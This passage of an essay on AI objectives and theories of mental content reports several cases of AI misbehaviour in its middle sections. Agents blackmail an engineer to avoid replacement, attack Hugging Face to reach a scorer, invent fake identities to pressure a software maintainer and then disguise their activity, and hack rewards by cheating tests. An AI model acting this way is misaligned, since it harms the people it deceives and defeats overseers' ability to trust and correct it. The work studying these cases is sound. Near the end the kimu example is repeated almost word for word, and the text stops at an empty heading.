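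Wentworth's pointers problem arises even if no model changes. People mostly value things they infer, such as other people's happiness. These are hidden variables in their own models, and the problem is to work out what, if anything, corresponds to them in the world or in a machine's model. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. He ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but he can't object to killings that none of the pictures show. The AI may conclude that he wants killings kept out of the news. In the hospital, a machine that learned from staff ratings of photographs might learn to keep suffering patients out of the frame.

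Some hidden variables correspond to nothing real. Someone might value the happiness of ghosts, for example, but a machine whose model has no ghosts has no variable for their happiness. People are an easier case because they exist and leave plenty of evidence. Natural latents might help a machine find the same people its designers have in mind, but the guarantee holds only if the machine and its designers already make the same predictions.

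Abram Demski replied to Wentworth that no one should impose a general method of matching the two models from outside. People often discover that something they valued isn't what they thought, and he would have the machine learn how they would want such cases resolved. That seems better than a half score that nobody chose. But the machine would then have more to learn from people, and it must already have identified the people it should learn from. The off-switch game assumes that it has. If a machine's model didn't distinguish the nurse from a recording of her voice, the machine would treat approval from the recording as hers.

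### Charging for side effects

Designers could instead try to protect people without describing them, by deducting points for any large change the machine makes to its surroundings. Some protection of this kind is needed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that an AI agent destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, so the owner couldn't use the server either. The agent could have asked the person with the secret to change a password. The paper compares this case to the frame problem, the long-standing problem of getting a machine to work out what its actions change and what they don't.

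A penalty on side effects needs a baseline to measure changes against. Suppose the baseline is the state of a hospital ward when a machine starts working there, and the machine is penalized for every difference from it. A patient who recovers and goes home changes the ward, so the penalty gives the machine an incentive to keep her in bed.

Penalizing the machine for changes from what would have happened if it had done nothing removes that reason but can create another. If the patient would have died without her medicine, her survival counts as a change, so after scoring its points for the delivery, the machine could reduce its penalty by letting her die some other way, a failure known as offsetting. The same baseline also gives the machine no reason to help a patient who collapses in front of it, because she would have collapsed anyway.

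Another approach, attainable utility preservation, deducts points when an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In the hospital, injuring the nurse who opens the doors would affect the agent's ability to pursue many of those goals, while injuring a patient who never leaves her bed might affect hardly any. The penalty would then protect people roughly in proportion to how much they help or hinder the agent, which is what the designers wanted to avoid. They could add goals about the patient's health, but they would again need to identify the patient.

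Uncertainty about preferences can also make a machine careful. Russell writes that a machine in an assistance game will generally be "minimally invasive", because it avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know. The machine is then cautious for the sake of what people might want, but confidence can remove that caution, as it did for Rob.

### Rules that no score can outbid

If an agent loses 100 points for injuring someone and gains 120 for a delivery, it comes out ahead by injuring someone to make the delivery. A larger penalty only raises the number of points needed to outweigh an injury. A constraint works differently, because it rules out some actions however much they would score.

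Ranking several scores in order can have a similar effect. The agent compares its options on the most important score and uses the next one only to break ties, so no number of deliveries can compensate for an injury. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends such priorities, which it calls "non-Archimedean". Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate scores to keep an agent open to correction. The paper counts an off switch as working only if the agent actually ends up off when it waits and the person chooses to switch it off. According to *The Oversight Game*, Nayebi's ordered scores provably meet criteria for accepting correction without requiring the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. Unlike the machine at the patient's door, such an agent wouldn't start bypassing the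 switch merely because it became confident about those preferences.

Strict priority has trouble with small risks. If preventing injuries always comes first, a machine that has a one in a billion chance of hitting someone on each trip should never leave its dock. If the priority covers injuries from any cause, the machine may instead have reason to lock everyone in their rooms. Designers could allow any trip with a risk below one in a million, but a million trips just under that limit would injure nearly one person on average.

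Philosophers have a similar dispute about Kant's prohibition on merely using people. Kant thought it had no exceptions. Others ask whether it would be wrong to use one person without her consent if that saved a million people from a nuclear attack. Some of them conclude that there is always a strong reason not to merely use people, but that saving enough lives can outweigh it. An objective based on this view would again use weights, though with a much larger penalty for merely using someone than most designers would think to set.

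A consent rule comes closest to treating the patient as a holder of claims. Suppose the machine may enter her room only if she agrees. A machine that asks only to get information stops asking once it is sure enough of the answer. One that follows the rule still asks, and stays outside if she refuses, even when it is certain that going in would be better for her. An observer could tell the two machines apart by their behavior in that situation. However, the rule needs exceptions because an unconscious patient can't agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an objection to accounts that require actual consent, using the case of a doctor who can save an unconscious patient only with an experimental treatment.

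Following the rule doesn't require the machine to value the patient. It could give her welfare no weight and treat her refusal like a locked door. It would then have a reason to look for a way around the rule, such as setting off the fire alarm so that she comes out. Scoring her welfare would give the machine a reason not to frighten her, and the rule would stop it from overriding her refusal for her own good. Designers who want both protections probably need both the score and the rule.

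Even a rule about a single button is hard to build into an agent. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off. *The Veto Variable* describes his proposed solution as an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer runs and wouldn't need to be uncertain about its objective. Such an agent would have no reason to stop the nurse from pressing the button or a cat from stepping on it.

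## How do present AI systems treat the people their tasks involve?

The delivery machine's designers wrote its score down, so an outsider could at least check whether it included the nurse. Large language models have no comparable written score to check. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that tests whether code works. Finally, a user gives the model an instruction, such as "get this medicine to Room 12 by noon".

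Any of these could count as the model's objective, but they differ in how they account for the nurse. Prediction doesn't score her welfare, though it rewards knowing a lot about nurses. Human graders probably mark down answers that would hurt someone. A program that tests code doesn't measure effects on people, and the instruction doesn't mention her. Training is usually over by the time the model reads the instruction. If the old scores still influence its choices, that is because training left something inside it that favours similar outcomes. This learned objective may not match any score the developers used.

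### What training rewards and what a system learns

Sometimes the training score rewards the wrong behavior. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about training language models, describes another case. If a model can't yet solve a set of problems but earns points for putting its answer in a box, it soon boxes every answer while its accuracy stays near zero.

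In goal misgeneralization, the reward is specified correctly, but the agent learns a different objective that earns the same reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on those levels, more training on them couldn't have distinguished between the two objectives.

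A penalty for hurting people could fail in the same way. Suppose the delivery machine loses 100 points for each injury, but trains in a corridor where everyone jumps aside. A machine that avoids people and one that ignores them would finish training with identical injury records. Their records would differ only after they met a patient who couldn't jump aside.

Thorstad accepts that such things happen, and one of his examples is an agent that learned to collect keys and neglect the chests they opened. But he expects the problem to shrink as systems train on a wider range of situations, and he points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. The first point seems right, since a few slow patients in the training corridor would have exposed the careless machine. The second is weaker, because a model can understand a request and do something else. A partly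 trained model answered 4 when Højmark and colleagues asked it for a random odd number but placed a stray block of text nearby suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

### Does the reward become the objective?

Researchers disagree about whether models generally come to pursue reward. Alex Turner argued against assuming that they do in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and the model needn't want the reward or even represent it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task, such as eating pizza, to doing the task without getting the reward.

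Models sometimes cheat on tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers into their code. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that this is a way of appearing to finish the task, which isn't the same as pursuing the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to nudge Claude, step by step, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the essay takes the middle position that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" but can count tampering with the tests as solving it.

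In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, one contributor argues that a training method with no concept of reward can still produce a model that plans to get it. Evolution can't plan, but it produced people who can. Another contributor expects smarter agents to pursue reward more strictly. But few people plan to have as many descendants as possible, so the evolution example also shows that a planner can pursue something other than what it was selected for.

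Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. He writes on his website, TurnTrout, that language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency to seek it. Their training data also includes claims that smart AIs always chase reward, and they may come to imitate this stereotype. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural guess at an AI's motive because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning. However, the same is true of related motives, such as seeking influence by being deployed.

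Watching a model work can't easily settle the matter, because one that wants to help and one that wants a good grade will often write the same code. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then calculated

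grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

The researchers applied this to several stages of an o3 training run that left out safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero. They also tested a case involving a person, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without it. The documents said that graders reward either honesty or completion at all costs. Which of these they said made little difference to the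 model's honesty early in training, but a large difference late in training.

To check that the method measures what it should, they tried it on a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is good evidence that a grader's preferences can take over part of what a model pursues. The value thesis is hard to refute if we infer an agent's real objective from whatever it does. The experiment helps with this problem because the researchers altered a belief and predicted which way the behaviour would move. It can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A finished model with safety training might also behave differently.

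### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known experiments on how agents treat people in their way come from Anthropic. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's description of one scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 could read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tested 16 models in 2025 and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models in simulated companies would take harmful actions under enough pressure, either to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running.

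In the blackmail scenario, the engineer is an obstacle and the secret is a resource, much as the paperclip argument predicts. But the inbox contains just those two facts, which by themselves practically suggest blackmail.

Newer models may do better. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage to test whether a prompting method for ethical reasoning would reduce harm. Four models went through each scenario three times with the new method and three times with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, for 48 runs in all. They clearly refused the espionage every time. Some of the blackmail answers hit the length limit before they finished, but the models were refusing in the reasoning up to that point, so there was no harm for the method to reduce.

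Each model was run only six times in each scenario. A model that resorted to blackmail one time in four would show no blackmail in six runs about 18% of the time. The scenarios had also been public for about a year, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

### Agents trying to understand a scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts to find out why. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They shared ideas with other agents, which was not supposed to be possible, and looked for a way to have the tasks marked as solved anyway.

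Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, 97 appeared to be interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Twenty-one joined partly to help other agents. About 60% seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding or reaching the scorer. Earlier coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

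OpenAI did not check the agents' transcripts for how they obtained their answers, and within hours the agents had answers that would have earned full marks. But they thought the scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Information about the scorer seemed valuable to them only because of this mistake.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept investigating. Most carried on, and one of these reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. One dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't its task.

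In one exchange, though, the agents decided against involving a person. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others for consent. Another, which had found the flaw that opened Hugging Face to attack, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the plan.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and one described this as altruistic. This counts somewhat against the view that each agent was simply maximizing its own score. The agents gave weight to others whom their instructions never mentioned, but these were mostly fellow agents, and concern for the people affected by their actions rarely changed what they did.

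These findings about motives are provisional. Wijk and colleagues, from Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR, couldn't run the main model involved. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the incident, to sort the transcripts, and had no time to check its list of motives carefully. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised that limit. The criticism is fair, because without the training history it is hard to tell whether the behaviour reflected a learned objective or a reaction to an impossible test.

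### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, an agent pressured a particular person during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The exercise tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

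In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed approval from one of the maintainers, who decide what the project accepts. The agent researched them, created several fake online identities and used these to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

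This person was an obstacle who would have become a resource by saying yes. The agent's task was to solve a security puzzle, but it still noticed the maintainers and worked out what might sway one of them. Presumably it had learned how people respond to pressure long before, from human writing. The case counts against the registration thesis and fits the earlier point that the paperclip maximizer would also have to understand anyone it meant to deceive.

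AISI concludes that the agent acted this way to complete its task, and that the test conditions contributed. Testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open, and no instruction ruled out social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding the task's limits. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and plans an outside review with METR.

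### Concerns that nobody put in the instruction

Models also consider people whom their instructions leave out. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked about giving everyone tumours, an idea he took from a story of Russell's. GPT-4o refused, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad hadn't given it that goal; the model supplied the usual reason for wanting cancer cured and used it to limit the instruction.

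The list of strategies is probably more informative than the refusal, because the question about tumours makes it almost obvious that something is wrong with the plan. But GPT-4o had no laboratory and no failed experiments to make a shortcut tempting.

*Narration-of-Thought* offers somewhat better evidence, since its models had the option of harming someone and none took it. Agents also took no such action against outsiders in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, although nobody had told them not to deceive anyone. But an agent may leave people alone because it has no use for them. A run is evidence of concern only if the agent saw that deceiving someone would help and still declined. The vetoed email comes close, although the agents may have been following a rule against social engineering without giving the researcher's interests any weight.

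### Pursuit, imitation or an artificial test?

If the agents were pursuing an objective, that would help explain why both real incidents began as attempts to pass a test, and why the o3 model's honesty depended on what it thought graders wanted. The objective evidently wasn't the one the testers had in mind. It may have been to get the task marked as complete, in which case a maintainer's consent would be irrelevant unless someone made it part of the task. This explanation fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chances for the group. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and only hoped that something useful would turn up.

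Imitation could fill some of those gaps. Human writing contains plenty of blackmailers, loyal comrades and conscientious doctors, and a model that learned from it can continue a story about any of them. One commenter on the Hugging Face investigation noticed a resemblance to "The Terrarium", a LessWrong story in which agents use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves, though this doesn't show that the models had read it. As an explanation, imitation predicts very little because it accounts equally well for a threat and a refusal. It also doesn't explain why the grader gap grew during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well whether or not a person would have written it.

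A third possibility is that the tests were so odd that they reveal little about ordinary use. Another commenter, citing the investigation, said that 30% to 40% of the targets in the hacking test were impossible, and pointed out that models in the test are instructed to hack. Such conditions help explain when agents misbehave, but something in the agents must still explain why they respond to an impossible task by attacking a company, or by inventing people to pressure a maintainer who was a real person, whatever the agent believed.

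Good behaviour in artificial tests is also open to doubt. A model might refuse to blackmail an engineer because it recognises a famous scenario and infers that refusing scores well. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model can pass honesty tests for this reason, then act differently when it thinks nobody is grading.

Their method could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders penalise harm to bystanders, and another on documents saying that graders check only whether the task is complete. Each copy would then have to get a medicine order approved by noon in a simulation where the quickest way is to lie to a pharmacist and the instructions don't mention lying. If only the first copy told the truth, its honesty towards the pharmacist would depend on what it had learned about graders. If both did, their honesty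 would have some other source. To test for imitation, the researchers could present the same scenario, with the same payoffs, once as a thriller and once as routine paperwork.

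## Can a signal mean something apart from any goal?

The o3 experiment depended on what the model believed about its graders. To have such a belief, a model needs an internal state that is about graders and can be wrong about them. The content thesis holds that an agent's objective determines what its internal states are about. Philosophers who study content mostly start with a more basic question: how can a brain cell or the needle on a dial be about anything? Some have tried to answer it without mentioning anyone's goals.

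### Counting bits

The engineer Claude Shannon published the standard theory of information in 1948. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, point out that he was working on how to send messages accurately and explicitly set aside what they meant. His theory measures how strongly two things are correlated:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

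Each term compares how often x and y occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the total is zero.

Suppose someone is in a corridor half the time, and a lamp is on exactly when they are there. The lamp and the person share one bit of information. A second lamp, on exactly when the corridor is empty, also shares one bit with the person, although anyone who knew the wiring would read the two lamps in opposite ways. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the person carries as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the person, but nobody would say that the person means that the lamp is on.

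Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, adds that Shannon's quantities are averages over all the signals that might arrive, and content can't be averaged. For example, one could average the number of bits in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but there is no average of the two messages' content.

### Smoke and fuel gauges

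Smoke means fire whether or not anybody wants to know about it. In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning. He argued that it can't be false, since it makes no sense to say that the smoke means fire but there is no fire. He contrasted it with the bell on a bus, where three rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings them by mistake.

Dretske exactly defines something close to natural meaning. A signal carries the information that something is so if its probability was below 1 given what the receiver already knew, and the signal raises it to 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes it certain that there is some.

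He insists on certainty partly because information should not be lost in copying. Suppose a lit lamp makes it 91% likely that someone is in the corridor, and a note makes it 91% likely that the lamp was lit. Someone who has only the note might have to put the chance that someone was in the corridor at about 83%. If 90% were enough for information, the lamp would carry information about the person and the note would carry information about the lamp, but the note would not carry the information that someone was in the corridor.

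On this definition, the information someone gets from a signal can depend on what they already know, but not on what they want. A chess player who has narrowed the position of an opponent's knight to two squares can work out where it is from hearing that it isn't on one of them. A driver planning a journey and a thief planning to siphon fuel from the tank get the same information from the fuel gauge. Dretske thinks information existed before minds did, and calls it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured".

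A signal's meaning may still depend on purposes. The gauge's spring could break, so the probability of petrol is never strictly 1 unless one sets some possibilities aside. Dretske calls the things one holds fixed "channel conditions" and admits that the choice of them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. A pilot might reasonably refuse to ignore a fault that a motorist would ignore.

### The frog and the pellet

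A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog flicks out its tongue at them. In a pond, the thing is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet somebody has rolled past. It seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly.

Information alone can't support that description. If pellets also set off the detector, its firing doesn't guarantee that a fly is there, so it never carries the information that there is a fly, even when there is one. At most it carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true in either case. Dretske accepts that false information isn't information, just as a decoy duck isn't a duck, and he agrees that beliefs can be false.

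The same problem affects any theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If foxes can cause that thought, then on this theory the thought is about cats or small foxes, and Joan is right. Anything that might have caused a mistaken thought instead becomes part of what the thought represents, so no thought can be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or small foxes".

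The problem can arise even when nobody has made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs. That person believes nothing false, but a theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question that caused it. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses a blow to the head as its example of a cause that the thought is not about.

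A signal can mean something other than its usual cause. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Even if nine slaps in ten were false alarms, the slap would still mean danger, because diving for nothing wastes a little energy, while staying up when there is a wolf can be fatal. One could instead define a signal's meaning as whatever causes it in good conditions, but would then have to say what makes conditions good.

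Jerry Fodor tried to avoid any such standard by asking whether one causal connection depends on another. Joan would not mistake foxes for cats if cats didn't cause her cat thoughts, but cats would still cause those thoughts even if foxes never did. This test works less well for the frog, because anything that stopped its detector responding to flies would presumably also stop it responding to pellets, and vice versa, so neither connection is more basic than the other.

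### What the detector is for

Ruth Millikan argues that a signal is about what it has to match for the system that uses it to perform its biological function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever past traits of that kind did that led natural selection to favour them, so a damaged pineal gland that can't make melatonin still has the function of making it. A function is something like a purpose, since a trait can fail to perform it, but nobody needs to have had that purpose in mind.

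In the frog's case, the system that uses the signal is the machinery that aims the tongue. Natural selection favoured that machinery because it fed the frog's ancestors. For it to feed them, there had to be food in front of them when the detector fired. On this account, the firing therefore means "frog food here, now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

A beaver's tail slap can mean danger even though it is usually a false alarm. This is because a signal only needs to have been right often enough for its benefits to outweigh the losses from false alarms, which may not be very often.

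Karen Neander starts from the same facts about selection but assigns the signal a different content. In her view, a perceptual state represents whatever the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye was selected for responding to small, dark, moving things, so its firing represents those things. Selection can't have favoured the eye for responding to nutritional value, because it has never done so.

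| The frog snaps at… | If content is whatever causes the firing | If content is food (Millikan) | If content is small, dark, moving things (Neander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | true | true | true |
| a dark pellet | true | false | true |
| an experimenter's hand, after brain damage | true | false | false |

So two theories that both appeal to function disagree about the pellet. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to the approach. Almost every time the detector helped an ancestral frog, the small dark thing was also food, so selection couldn't separate the two descriptions. There was the same ambiguity in the training of the agent rewarded for collecting coins.

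Dretske describes a similar case, in which some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. The signal from their internal magnets is then false if its function is to indicate low oxygen, but accurate if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

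Defenders have tried to pick out one description of what the frog's visual state is about. Neander argues that the eye responds to light from a fly as a means of responding to the fly, so the state is about the fly's visible features and not the light. This settles how far away the content is, but not whether it is food or a dark moving thing. Neander had also objected that Millikan's method would make the content absurdly specific, such as "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", since a sick or dead frog passes on few genes. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of signalling them.

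The rest of the dispute depends on what content is supposed to explain. Neander's version fits the way scientists study vision, where a system works out surface features before anything deeper, while Millikan's explains why the frog's snapping was worth doing. Kingsbury notes that some theories of this kind cover only very basic representations, and asks for which states indeterminacy would be a fault. Indeterminacy may not be a fault in a frog's states, since a frog has no use for the distinction between food and small dark things, but it would be much worse in a human belief, such as the belief that lunch is ready.

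### A man with no past

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's theory none of his states has a function or is about anything, and he doesn't perceive a car even when he steps out of its way.

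Many people take this as proof that the theory is wrong. The same account of eyes, nerves and muscles explains why Davidson and Swampman each stepped aside, so it is odd that "he saw the car coming" should be true of only one of them.

Supporters can reply that the theory was never meant to capture everyday judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the theory with chemistry, where being able to recognise water doesn't make someone an expert on what water is. A metal disc that formed by chance in a riverbed isn't a coin, even if it works in a vending machine. Most of these philosophers already accept that two physically identical beings can have thoughts about different things because their surroundings or histories differ.

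Nicholas Shea's theory softens the result. He allows a state to gain its function by having helped the system it belongs to survive, so Swampman's states could come to be about cars after he had dodged a few. They would still have no content on his first walk home. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a theory that bases content on what a system's states do for it now.

### Scrambling what a system knows

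Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory of meaning starts from self-maintenance, an idea they take from a tradition that grounds meaning in living bodies. They object to Millikan's approach because it covers only things with the right kind of history. They also object to defining meaning by an assigned goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal and not for the system.

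Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. To measure it, they let the system run normally and record its viability, or how well it is persisting, at some later time. They then compare this with its viability when part of the correlation between the system and its surroundings is scrambled before the run. The semantic information is the smallest amount of information that can be left in place without any loss of viability.

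Some birds store food around a forest and remember where. If someone moved each bird to a randomly chosen forest, many would starve, so their memories contain semantic information. By contrast, swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how fast they crumble, and moving a hurricane to another stretch of equally warm ocean doesn't change how long it lasts.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also give an example with numbers. Food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat anything in its own place or the next one. It has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't matter which of these it is. The agent needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in the middle three:

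2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.6 × log₂(5/3) = 1.37 bits

About 60% of the agent's information is therefore semantic. To see what happens with less, suppose that the agent walks to the place its information indicates and stays there, and that viability is its chance of eating.

| What the agent's information still distinguishes | Bits | Chance of eating |
|---|---|---|
| all five places | 2.32 | 100% |
| left end, right end, middle three | 1.37 | 100% |
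| an end or the middle three, but not which end | 0.97 | 80% |
| nothing | 0 | 76% |

If the agent could eat from two places away, it would never have to move, and none of its information would be semantic, even though it would know as much about the food as before. The measure of semantic information resembles the value of information in this respect, but it depends on the agent's continued existence rather than its score. Swampman has plenty of semantic information from his first step, because scrambling the information he gets about cars through his eyes would soon kill him.

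The theory explains error less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information lowers its viability, as when a mutant bacterium detects food and swims away from it. But the bacterium has accurate information about the food and responds to it wrongly.

The pellet is a harder case. Suppose the detector fires equally reliably at flies and pellets, and there are nine flies to every pellet. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a state as the probabilities it gives for the environment once all meaningless correlations have been scrambled. The content of the firing is then a 90% chance of a fly and a 10% chance of a pellet. This content allows for a pellet, so no particular firing is false, and the disjunction problem remains.

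### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated animal. It moves at a constant speed over a square field, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. Food appears and decays at random. The animal turns towards food it senses within a distance R and collects any food within a smaller distance r.

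The researchers added errors to the direction the forager turns. If the error can fall anywhere within a fraction η of the full circle, each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. They measured the forager's average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels.

Small heading errors hardly affected the forager's lifetime, but beyond a certain point lifetimes fell steeply. The forager collects everything within r of its path, so it will collect food at the edge of its range, R, if its heading is off by less than the angle whose sine is r/R. In the simulations, R was four times r, so the largest safe error was about 14.5 degrees either way. That is 8% of a circle, or 3.6 bits per detection. A forager with at least that much information lived about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. With a completely random sensor, the paper's formula gives a lifetime of less than one full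 tank.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two distances. It did not change when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or had it search by wandering at random. If the forager could sense food from twice as far away, it would need about one more bit, because the same error in direction causes a wider miss over a longer distance. If food is plentiful enough, though, a forager with a random sensor lives more or less for ever and no longer needs to know where the food is.

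Lifetimes still varied slightly above the threshold. A slightly wrong heading leads to the food by a longer path, so each extra bit of accuracy presumably adds a little to the forager's life. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's strict rule, which allows no loss, there would be no limit to how much of this information counted as semantic. The 3.6-bit figure therefore depends on deciding that small losses don't matter.

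Sowinski and colleagues write that viability, unlike a utility function, comes from within the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and stress that the scientist chooses how to measure viability. They measure it by how well a system avoids disorder, and concede that a human and a rhinoceros could both score well, so the measure wouldn't detect one turning into the other.

### Surviving, functioning and having an objective

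Even if survival can supply a standard for meaning, that standard differs from an agent's objective. Suppose the delivery machine is scored on one delivery and has enough battery for the trip. The patient is in one of four rooms, and the charger is in one of two places. Under the machine's objective, the two bits that identify the room matter and the one bit that locates the charger does not. But if the hospital keeps the machine whether or not it delivers, only the charger affects its survival over the following week, so by the survival standard the bit about the charger is the semantic one.

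Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that an agent nearly always has to exist to score well on its objective, so viability captures something that almost all objectives share. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and it has the same limits. Knowing where the charger is helps a machine with most objectives, but which room it should go to depends on its particular objective.

Biological function differs from both survival and what a creature wants. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so knowing where a bear is can shorten the bee's life while serving the function of its sting. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu separates function from what a creature wants. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy that state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. They survive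 only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which have a brain state that is triggered by red and draws them towards it. This keeps them away from their predators, the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf nearby. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red, since the kimu would walk up to a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf. Millikan accepts that her theory rules out this reading, while Neander's theory agrees with Pietroski. Whoever is right, the kimu want to see red, but selection favoured them for avoiding snorf. A theory that derives content from function therefore doesn't support the claim that an agent's objective determines content.

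### False rings

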